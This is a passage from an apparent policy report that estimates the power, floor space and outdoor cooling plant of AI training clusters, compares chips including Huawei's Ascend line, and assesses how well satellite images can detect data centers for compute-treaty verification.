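The towers are small but need a steady water supply. Parker gives 2.6 million gallons per MW per year for a conventional system with towers, or about 27,000 liters per MW per day. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list a higher figure for water-cooled chillers, about 1.9 liters per kilowatt-hour, or 46,000 liters per MW per day. At these rates, the 10^26 run on H100s would use between 1.6 and 2.8 million liters a day. Dry coolers use almost no water but take up more ground, so an operator needs either the water or the extra area.

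### The outdoor plant scales with megawatts

Backup generators stand beside the cooling equipment, and larger sites also have a substation that lowers the voltage of the incoming supply. Rough allowances, including clearance, are 35 square meters per MW for air-cooled chillers, 35 for diesel generators and 60 for the substation. These total 130 square meters per MW, regardless of how dense the racks indoors are.

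With conventional servers, this outdoor plant is slightly more than half the size of the computer hall. It is about twice the size of the hall with four-server H100 racks, and about four times the size with GB200 or Rubin racks. The GPU racks for the 40,000 Rubin chips that Nvidia advertises for a 100 MW site would fit into a quarter of a soccer field, including aisles, while the outdoor plant would cover nearly two fields.

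Whether the cooling plant takes up more ground than the whole building depends on the building's design. The plant would cover more ground than a compact building for GB200s, but less than half as much as a building with Abilene's proportions, so outdoor equipment doesn't dominate every AI site. Because racks are now denser, an observer can no longer infer a small load from a small building, but can still infer one from a small cooling plant if they know its type.

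The same split appears in Nvidia's DSX POD, announced in October 2026. It puts Vera Rubin racks, their wiring and their internal liquid cooling into factory-built containers, which partners plan to deliver from early 2027. Nvidia says installation can take as little as 14 days instead of six months. But that applies only to a site where the power supply and outdoor cooling are already installed.

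The plant at a site can be larger or smaller than a training run requires. Charlie Boyle, who heads Nvidia's DGX systems, told Data Center Dynamics that many customers provide 1.3 to 1.5 times a rack's power to cover short peaks, though newer power supplies should make this unnecessary. Backup generators often match a site's peak load, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than that. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so it needs backup power less than a bank or a hospital does.

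A training site may also have no visible substation. A load of a few megawatts can usually connect to the local distribution grid through ordinary transformers, so the 10^24 and 10^25 runs may not need a substation. Some larger sites keep theirs indoors, particularly in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

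### Buildings that show little cooling

Amazon's standard data center is the best-known exception to the rule about cooling plant. It has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says that one building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. If the building relies on outside air that enters and leaves through its walls, a 30 MW heat load needs about 2,200 cubic meters of air per second. At 2.5 meters per second, that requires about 860 square meters of intake, or a strip of louvers about 4 meters high along a 200-meter wall, and the same area again for exhaust. Little of either would be visible from directly above.

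At 147 MW, the same wall would need louvers 21 meters high, which fits Epoch AI's expectation that the design will become less viable as power densities rise. Cooling is also only one part of the plant. The Federation of American Scientists could still pick out rows of backup generators beside the buildings at an Amazon site in Mississippi.

Small clusters are a more lasting exception. Supermicro sells a cabinet that transfers heat from a rack's liquid loop to the room's air, so a building with enough air conditioning may need no new outdoor equipment. One GB200 rack, enough for the 10^24 run in 8-bit arithmetic, gives off about 140 kW with its supporting equipment, roughly the cooling load of 1,400 square meters of offices.

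## How big are the clusters that trained known frontier models?

Meta and DeepSeek have each published enough about one large training run to test the conversion from training compute to megawatts. Epoch AI's conversion factors imply that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, needed a cluster of about 31 MW, and that DeepSeek-V3, released that December, needed about 4 MW. The largest AI campuses of late 2026 have more than 1,000 MW, but they do much more than train one model, and the companies don't disclose how much of a campus a single run uses.

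### Three runs from 2022 to 2024

OpenAI has never disclosed the hardware or training compute used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates the compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The usual chip count, roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100s running for 90 to 100 days, comes from a 2023 SemiAnalysis article that OpenAI has not confirmed. Nvidia rates its eight-chip A100 server at 6.5 kW, which works out to about 1.2 kW of facility power per chip and 30 MW for the cluster. The chip count and the compute estimate agree, but Epoch AI probably drew on the same leak, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is correct.

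Meta was much more open. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company trained a model with 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on up to 16,384 H100s from a cluster of about 24,000. The model learned from 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and Meta puts the training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 1.9 kW per chip, the run needed 31 MW and the whole cluster about 46 MW. Meta doesn't give the total power, but it says the data center's draw could change by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together, which is consistent with a run of this size.

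DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days on the full cluster. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

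| Model | Chips | Training compute | Facility power | Building | Who reported the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 25,000 A100s | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate) | 30 MW | Unknown | Outsiders, unconfirmed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Meta) | 31 MW | 4,000–10,000 m² | Meta |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (from DeepSeek's figures) | 3.9 MW | 500–1,200 m² | DeepSeek |

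The power figures are all converted from chip counts. The building sizes are also estimates, based on a range of 130 to 320 square meters per MW for H100s.

Meta and DeepSeek both finished training in less than the 90 days of the reference runs. Spread over 90 days, the same training would have drawn about 27 MW for Llama and 2.5 MW for DeepSeek-V3.

### How far off the formula is

The conversion from compute to chips assumes 40 percent utilization, and the conversion from chips to megawatts relies on Nvidia's power ratings. Both steps can be checked against public figures.

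For the first step, Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.8 million chip-hours for the 405B model, and DeepSeek gives 2.66 million for its main training stage. For the second, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives about 50,000 GB200 chips and 103 MW of IT power for each building on that campus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a SpaceX stock-market filing that gives chip counts and megawatts for successive stages of the company's site in Memphis, Tennessee.

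| Check | Reported | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, chip-hours | 30.8 million | 26.7 million | −13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 main stage, chip-hours | 2.66 million | 2.31 million | −13% |
| One Abilene building, 50,000 GB200 chips, IT power | 103 MW | 95 MW | −8% |
| Colossus 2, 110,000 GB200 chips, server power | 210 MW | 183 MW | −13% |
| Colossus 2, 110,000 GB300 chips, server power | 220 MW | 208 MW | −6% |

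The formula underestimates every time. For the two training runs, the reason is utilization, which was about 35 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak in both cases when averaged over all the chip-hours used. Meta measured 38 to 43 percent during its run, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI hardware. Failures and restarts probably account for most of the difference, and the model card's total may also include some later training. A separate calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.5 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, 10 percent below the reported total.

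Epoch AI takes "compute power" in SpaceX's filing to mean the power of the GPU servers alone. If SpaceX meant all IT equipment, the formula's estimate would be almost exactly right for the GB200 chips and 8 percent too high for the GB300s.

The formula may instead overestimate the power of an older cluster, Colossus 1, the first of the Memphis sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists it at 200,000 chips and 300 MW in March 2025. If all of those chips were H100s, the formula gives 291 MW of IT power or 378 MW of facility power. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, cites a utility document from May 2025 in which the site had 150 MW of grid power and its operator wanted another 150, so the 300 MW may describe the whole site's supply. In that case, the formula's facility figure is 26 percent too high.

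The 13 percent error means that a 10^25 FLOP run on H100s needs closer to 7 MW than 6, but it is small compared with the sixfold effect of letting a run take 180 days instead of 30. On GB200 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, both steps of the calculation seem to give underestimates, so the real power may be 25 to 30 percent higher than calculated earlier.

The 8-bit estimates could be much further off. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit arithmetic. The run reached only about 17 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak. At an assumed 40 percent, the formula would have predicted about 890 chips, but DeepSeek used 2,048. This is one run, on chips with deliberately slow links, so it doesn't justify doubling every 8-bit figure. But until someone publishes a better-documented case, the 8-bit rows look more like lower limits than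 best guesses.

### DeepSeek-V3's four megawatts

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a capable model trained on a small cluster. Its training run was three times the draft treaty's limit, yet the cluster would have fit in a building smaller than many supermarkets, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect such runs.

The arithmetic is credible because the model's size, the amount of text and the chip-hours fit together at a plausible utilization. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, repeats the count of 2,048 chips and contrasts it with rivals' clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands. However, the arithmetic supports the chip-hours more than the chip count. A cluster of 4,096 chips could have done the same work in 28 days at twice the power, and outsiders must rely on DeepSeek's own account of how many chips it used.

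The figure's omissions are a bigger issue. DeepSeek states that its total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. The company also owned other chips, including about 10,000 A100s in Fire-Flyer 2, a separate cluster it had already described, which would need perhaps 10 MW. Its computing has since spread further. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies with infrastructure in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

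The widely cited training cost of $5.576 million has the same limits, and it assumes DeepSeek rented its chips for $2 an hour each. Buying 2,048 chips at the 2025 price of an H100 would have cost over $60 million.

The 4 MW figure is a fair estimate of the smallest site that could have trained DeepSeek-V3, though an operator willing to train for longer could have used a smaller one. Trial runs don't raise the size of the largest cluster needed, because they are mostly small jobs that a developer can do at different times or in different places. Someone copying a published design could also skip many of them. The figure is a poor guide for an inspector trying to find DeepSeek as an organization, which would have been considerably easier to notice than the V3 run alone.

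### The largest campuses in late 2026

Epoch AI now tracks 96 AI data centers with a combined facility power of 19.6 GW. The table below lists four of the largest, plus the largest Chinese site with a published estimate. The facility power figures are Epoch AI's IT power figures multiplied by its default PUEs, except at Abilene, where the figure is based on 147 MW per building. H100-equivalents follow Epoch AI's 8-bit definition.

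| Campus | Users | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Facility power | Site area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | About 440,000 GB200 and GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,320 MW | 75,000 m² for one building |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | About 400,000 GB200 and GB300 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,180 MW | 4.5 km² |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | Over 1 million, mostly Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | 4.9 km² |
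| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | About 210,000 B300 | 536,000 | 471 MW | 570 MW | 3.0 km² |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | ByteDance (speculative) | Ascend 910C, number unknown | 123,000 | 221 MW | 310 MW | Unknown |

The evidence behind these rows varies a good deal. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there, with 618 MW. Epoch AI added the other two by assuming they would take as long to finish as the earlier ones. *Inside Stargate AI's massive Texas data center campus* (2025) gives the site area as 1,100 acres, about twelve times the floor area of the buildings.

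The chip count for Colossus 2 is the sum of the stages in SpaceX's filing. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure of roughly 770,000 GPUs drawing nearly 1 GW. That is about 1.3 kW per chip, well below the rated draw per chip of a GB200 or GB300 server, so SpaceX's lower count is more plausible. One of the Colossus 2 buildings is a former warehouse of about 810,000 square feet.

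Gauld and colleagues also offer a rare physical check on whether the site is running. Its electricity comes from a gas plant about 1.5 km away, where SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has installed 1,771 MW of turbines. Using a NASA satellite instrument that measures air pollution, they first detected the plant's exhaust plume in December 2025 and watched emissions rise through August 2026. The increase lagged behind turbine installation, which suggests that the plant ran well below full capacity. Most of the turbines lacked pollution controls, and if the plant had emitted at the levels in its permit, the plume would have been too faint to detect with this method.

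New Carlisle ranks first by IT power but third by computing speed because its Trainium2 chips do less work per watt. Its lead in power is uncertain because Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts the last two buildings as operating based on a rule of thumb about how long a data center takes to start working after its roof is finished. Without those buildings, the site would have 910 MW and rank behind Colossus 2. The firmest number comes from the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. The site covers 1,200 acres, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025).

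Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes Prometheus as a mixture of weatherproof tents, rented halls and ordinary data centers along the length of a business park, so it hardly looks like one facility. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* gives the tract's size as 740 acres. In August 2026, infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents in one group, and Epoch AI counted only those four as operating.

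Even Epoch AI's own figures for a site can differ by a third between versions. An undated version of its overview lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, compared with 946 MW in the table. It also lists Prometheus at 676 MW, a level that Epoch AI, on its page for that site, projects only for the end of November 2026.

#### The Chinese sites

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* relies mostly on satellite images, and the chips' owner and user are both guesses. VNET, which runs the campus, has said that it handles training-related work. Power is a poor guide to computing speed at these sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei* describe campuses with 170 and 169 MW of IT power, but the first has 81,000 H100-equivalents and the second has 32,000. Epoch AI believes Alibaba's campus uses H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules.

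A larger Chinese site may exist. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that the developer of the GLM models has finished the site and begun to use part of it. Nobody has disclosed the location, and SBS News' *중국 AI 기업 즈푸, 자국산 반도체로 데이터센터 완공*, relaying a Bloomberg story, gives the number of chips only as more than 10,000. Even at 5 kW each, 10,000 chips would need only 50 MW, so either the actual number is far above 10,000 or most of the 1 GW capacity has no chips yet.

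### How much of a campus one run takes

If all of Colossus 2 worked on one job at 35 percent utilization, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about two and a half hours and Llama's in a little over a day. In 90 days it could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, three times the largest reference run. There is no sign that anyone devotes the whole site to one job. SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes programming software. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that operators can divide a data center among users and run many jobs at once. Some of those jobs answer users' questions, and others are experiments.

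In 2024, training runs were larger relative to the sites that existed. Training Llama 3.1 405B used up to two-thirds of its cluster. The chips it used had about a fifth of the computing speed of the largest site in August 2024, Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, which Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100-equivalents. They would make up 1.5 percent of Colossus 2.

Neither developers nor outsiders seem to have published training compute figures for the closed frontier models of 2026. In one of the more specific recent claims about hardware, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of that claim as still needing examination. Any estimate of the size of a 2026 training run based on the size of a campus is therefore a guess.

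The guess could be too low as well as too high. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, had a million Trainium2 chips across three states. About half of them must have been outside Indiana. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes how Meta connects rented capacity elsewhere in the region to the Prometheus training cluster. Epoch AI's counts don't establish how large a cluster is, because Epoch AI groups buildings less than about 10 km apart whether or not a network joins them. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than twice what any single campus has today.

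A small run inside a very large campus is harder for an observer to detect. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. At Colossus 2, that would leave at least 260 MW unused, more than eight times the power needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. A new run the size of Llama's could start and finish without changing the site's power draw by more than it ordinarily varies.

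These very large sites also don't show how small a site outsiders can find. Epoch AI generally includes sites that will reach about 100 MW of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and it learns of many of them from company announcements and news reports. Its database covers an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. The clusters that trained GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would all have fallen well below the 100 MW threshold as standalone sites.

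## How much more power does an actor with older or Chinese-made chips need?

A developer who can't get Nvidia's newest systems needs roughly two to five times as much electricity for the same training run. With the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, the developer needs about seven times as much. This matters most for China, where US export rules restrict which AI chips companies can buy and Huawei is the leading domestic designer.

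### Why the same work takes more energy

A chip made on an older manufacturing process uses more energy for each multiplication. Every time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges the capacitance in itself and in the wires attached to it. The energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Newer processes lower the capacitance by shrinking the transistors and shortening the wires, and they usually allow a slightly lower voltage.

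SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is limited to older processes because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of the country. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. Density is only a rough guide to energy use, though. Huawei hopes to catch up in density by stacking layers of transistors, but Epoch AI expects its stacked chips to remain less power-efficient than single-layer chips of the same density.

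Slower chips also need more networking. Huawei's Ascend 910C is less than a third as fast as a GB200 chip, so replacing one GB200 takes more than three 910Cs. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of them across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Copper cables are too short to link that many chips, so the system uses optical fiber. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 transceivers, the devices that convert between electrical signals and light. If we assume each draws 5 to 10 watts, together they use 35 to 70 kW, or 6 to 12 percent of the system's power. The switches draw additional power. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each group of eight accelerators has seven switch chips on board and connects to a further layer of switches.

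Utilization may also fall when more chips have to exchange results. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's engineers report 30 percent utilization on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from about 19 percent before they optimized the software. That is slightly below the 35 percent that Meta and DeepSeek achieved on Nvidia chips. Utilization can be low on new Nvidia chips too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for a training run on B300s, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts.

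Worse for the operator, the run may never finish. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

### CloudMatrix 384 against the GB200 NVL72

The most complete public comparison is from SemiAnalysis, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

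| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion per second) | 2,500 | 780 | 0.31 |
| Peak speed of the system (trillion per second) | 180,000 | 300,000 | 1.7 |
| System power, including networking and storage | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per trillion operations per second | 0.81 W | 1.87 W | 2.3 |

Three CloudMatrix systems have the same peak speed as five GB200 racks, but they draw 1,677 kW instead of 725 kW.

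The current version of the article by Patel and colleagues gives slightly different ratios, with CloudMatrix drawing 4.1 times as much power in total and 2.5 times as much per operation. If the 559 kW figure for CloudMatrix is unchanged, the GB200 system would draw about 136 kW instead of 145. That is almost exactly Nvidia's 120 kW per rack plus Epoch AI's 14 percent for other IT equipment. The difference therefore seems to come from the overhead assumed for Nvidia's system, and any per-operation ratio from 2.3 to 2.5 is reasonable.

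The 910C's peak speed is less certain than the table suggests. The training logs behind *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) imply a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second, probably for one of the two pieces of silicon in each 910C. Together, the two would reach 706 trillion, so the chip might need about 10 percent more power than the table shows for the same work.

The number format makes a much bigger difference. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, while the GB200 doubles its speed in that format. A developer who trains in 8-bit on GB200s could therefore need only a fifth as much power as a rival with 910Cs. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because DeepSeek-V3's training reached only a small share of its chips' 8-bit peak.

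### The other chips

For chips without a complete system comparison, the power figures come from server ratings and Epoch AI's conversion factors.

- **A100 and H200.** The A800, the Chinese-market version of the A100, has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second according to *EvoSkillRec* (2026), and the A100 has the same peak. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its computing speed and server power rating are the same.
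- **H20.** The commonly reported peak is 148 trillion. Epoch AI's estimates for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus work out to 0.79 kW of IT power per chip, but they come from a model of the site and not from a meter.
- **Ascend 910B.** This is the weakest entry. An anonymous specifications site, in EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, gives 320 trillion operations per second and 400 watts. The first-generation Ascend 910 has a similar speed on paper, since CMC (2021) lists up to 2,560 trillion for a server with eight. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* gives a maximum of 5.6 kW for that server, and the table below applies this rating to the 910B.
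- **Ascend 950DT.** Huawei lists a cabinet of 64 chips at 31,100 trillion 16-bit operations per second and about 100 kW. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives September 30 as the start of sales in China for cloud access to Ascend 950 clusters.

The next table assumes 40 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.3 for every chip. "Useful FLOP per joule" means training operations per joule of facility electricity.

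| Chip | Peak, 16-bit (trillion per second) | IT power per chip | Useful FLOP per joule (trillion) | Power for the same run (GB200 = 1) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2,500 | 1.90 kW | 0.40 | 1 | Vendor ratings |
| H200 | 989 | 1.45 kW | 0.21 | 1.9 | Vendor ratings |
| Ascend 910C | 780 | 1.46 kW | 0.16 | 2.5 | Independent analysis |
| Ascend 910B | 320 | 0.80 kW | 0.12 | 3.3 | Vendor claims, partly for an older chip |
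| A100 | 312 | 0.93 kW | 0.10 | 3.9 | Vendor ratings |
| Ascend 950DT | 486 | 1.78 kW | 0.08 | 4.8 | Vendor claims |
| H20 | 148 | 0.79 kW | 0.06 | 7.0 | Reported speed, modeled power |

Surprisingly, Huawei's newest chip appears to need more power per operation than its predecessor. Some of the difference could be unreal, because 100 kW may be what the cabinet's power supply can deliver and not what the chips draw. But Huawei also sells an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs, and its ratings of 3,400 trillion operations per second and at most 14.5 kW imply even more power per operation.

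Part of the difference may be real. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the 950's two main pieces of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably to get more working chips out of each wafer. Epoch AI also expects the 950 to rely much more on SMIC, whereas TSMC made many of the 910C's parts. The 950DT supports 8-bit training at nearly twice its 16-bit speed. A 10^26 run in that format would need about 81 MW, roughly what the 910C needs in 16-bit and five times what GB200s need in 8-bit.

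The H20 ranks last only in training. Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry* cites experts who say current Chinese chips use 30 to 50 percent more electricity than the H20 for each token they produce. Producing tokens depends heavily on memory speed, which Nvidia left largely intact in the H20.

### The reference runs on each chip

These are the 90-day runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

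| Chip | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Facility power | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1,290 | 3.2 MW | 12,900 | 32 MW |
| H200 | 3,250 | 6.1 MW | 32,500 | 61 MW |
| Ascend 910C | 4,120 | 7.8 MW | 41,200 | 78 MW |
| Ascend 910B | 10,000 | 10 MW | 100,000 | 104 MW |
| A100 | 10,300 | 12 MW | 103,000 | 124 MW |
| Ascend 950DT | 6,600 | 15 MW | 66,000 | 153 MW |
| H20 | 21,700 | 22 MW | 217,000 | 223 MW |

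Less favorable assumptions would raise the Chinese figures. China's data centers had an average PUE of 1.48 at the end of a three-year efficiency plan that began in 2021, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. With that PUE and the 30 percent utilization of the Pangu run, the 10^26 run on 910Cs would need 118 MW instead of 78 MW. A new AI site is probably more efficient than the national average, so 118 MW is a cautious upper estimate.

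Using older or Chinese-made chips can increase the floor space needed more than the power needed. CloudMatrix averages 35 kW per rack, so the 10^26 run would fill about 1,700 racks and 5,200 square meters of hall, including aisles, compared with about 1,150 square meters for GB200s. The 950DT cabinets are denser, but a full system of 8,192 chips still covers about 1,000 square meters, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. The 10^26 run would need eight of those systems.

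### Which chips an evader in China would hold

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Half will be 950PRs, which have slower memory and which Huawei designed for the first stage of answering a user's question. Another 430,000 will be 910Cs and 320,000 will be 950DTs, which are better suited to training.

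That supply is small for a national AI industry but large enough for one secret project. The 10^26 run would take about a tenth of the year's 910Cs or a fifth of its 950DTs. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If those are all full 384-chip systems, 107 of them would be enough for the run.

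Some Chinese companies also have access to better chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that in January 2026 the US government began considering H200 exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Beijing then restricted imports. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters, as cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

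The larger number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended in October and then stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At roughly the 2025 price of an H100, that would buy fewer than 80,000 chips. But even the smaller number matters, because a company with 10,000 H200s could complete the 10^25 run in a month at 19 MW, or the 10^26 run in about ten months.

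Nobody seems to have a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200), which the US bars from export to China. The patterns can't show where the chips were, and Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, a practice that a US rule of November 2026 aims to stop.

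Leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mostly to run finished models, according to Inc. Russia. A secret project with a choice of hardware would probably do the same, so an inspector can't assume that a secret Chinese cluster would need all the extra power that Ascend chips require. The H200 figures are a sensible middle case for China, and a GB200 cluster would be the hardest to detect.

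### When the penalty helps a searcher

If some method could reliably find facilities down to 10 MW, the 10^24 run would fall below that threshold and the 10^26 run above it on every chip in the table. The choice of chip would matter for runs in between, such as the 10^25 run, which needs 3 MW on GB200s but 15 MW on 950DTs.

Someone with 910Cs could also extend a run from 90 days to a little over seven months and draw no more power than a 90-day run on GB200s, but the longer run would still use 2.5 times as much electricity in total.

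The cost of that electricity is unlikely to deter a government. Tom's Hardware gives a 2025 price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions. At that price, the 10^26 run on 950DTs would use about $19 million of electricity. The chips would cost $1.3 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that local governments also cut power bills by up to half for some large data centers that use domestic chips. Patel and colleagues conclude that China is short of chips, not power.

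A larger load does not necessarily stand out either. Carbon Brief cites a Chinese official who expected data centers to produce up to 1 percent of the country's carbon dioxide emissions by the end of 2025. If so, they draw about 20,000 MW on average, assuming national emissions of 11 billion tonnes and 0.6 kg per kilowatt-hour. The 78 MW that the 10^26 run needs on 910Cs would be 0.4 percent of that. A 78 MW site would be easier to notice than a 32 MW one, but a searcher would still have to distinguish it from ordinary data centers that draw as much.

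## How small a data center can satellite photographs find?

An analyst with the right satellite photograph can probably recognize an ordinary data center of 10 MW or more. That figure comes from one small test, but it is plausible given how engineers cool these buildings. The evidence for smaller sites is thin and mostly discouraging. Photographs are much more useful for measuring a known site than for searching a large country for one.

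### What each resolution shows

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency provides free images from its Sentinel-2 satellites with 10-meter pixels, and Epoch AI uses them to date the clearing of land and the appearance of new buildings. Each pixel covers 100 square meters, so a building at OpenAI's Abilene site fills about 465 pixels, while a compact 1,300-square-meter building for 10 MW of H100s fills 13. With 13 pixels, an analyst can see that something new has appeared but can hardly tell what it is.

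An analyst needs pixels of 50 cm or less to identify the parts of a data center, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Counting the fans on air-cooled chillers requires pixels of 30 cm or less, because those fans are usually a little under a meter across.

| Pixel size | Typical source | What an analyst can make out | Pixels across a 5.5 m cooling-tower fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, free | Cleared land, new roads, large roofs | Less than 1 |
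| 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Halls, generators, substations, cooling towers | 11 |
| 30 cm or less | The sharpest commercial satellites, aircraft | Individual fans on chillers | 18 or more |

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, one pass over a country the size of China would cost around $140 million, and images at that price may not have the highest resolution. A government could afford that, and the richest governments have their own satellites, but a research group can't, so it needs a hint about where to look.

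Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Mississippi knowing little more than the county. A New York Times report had mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, which covers roughly 1,900 square kilometers. Epoch AI's researchers searched the county in Google Earth, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Both searches covered small areas and found very large buildings of a familiar design.

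### Cooling units, generators and a substation

From above, data center halls and warehouses both look like big flat roofs, often white. Analysts tell them apart mostly by what surrounds them. A large building with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse.

The cooling equipment is the most useful sign. Cooling towers appear as blocks with a few large round openings on top, and air-cooled chillers as long boxes with a grid of small fans. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, but their cooling towers are usually outside. Backup generators look like rows of shipping containers beside the hall, without fans and sometimes with exhaust stacks. A substation in the United States is typically a gray slab covered with metal frames, boxes and cables. In China it is often inside a plain rectangular building and can be identified only by the cables coming out.

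Hospitals have generators, factories have substations, and many large buildings have cooling towers, so Epoch AI relies on the combination to identify data centers. The Federation of American Scientists says the hall at Colossus 1 in Memphis might not be identifiable without the equipment around it. Even the combination can mislead when a nearby substation serves a neighboring site.

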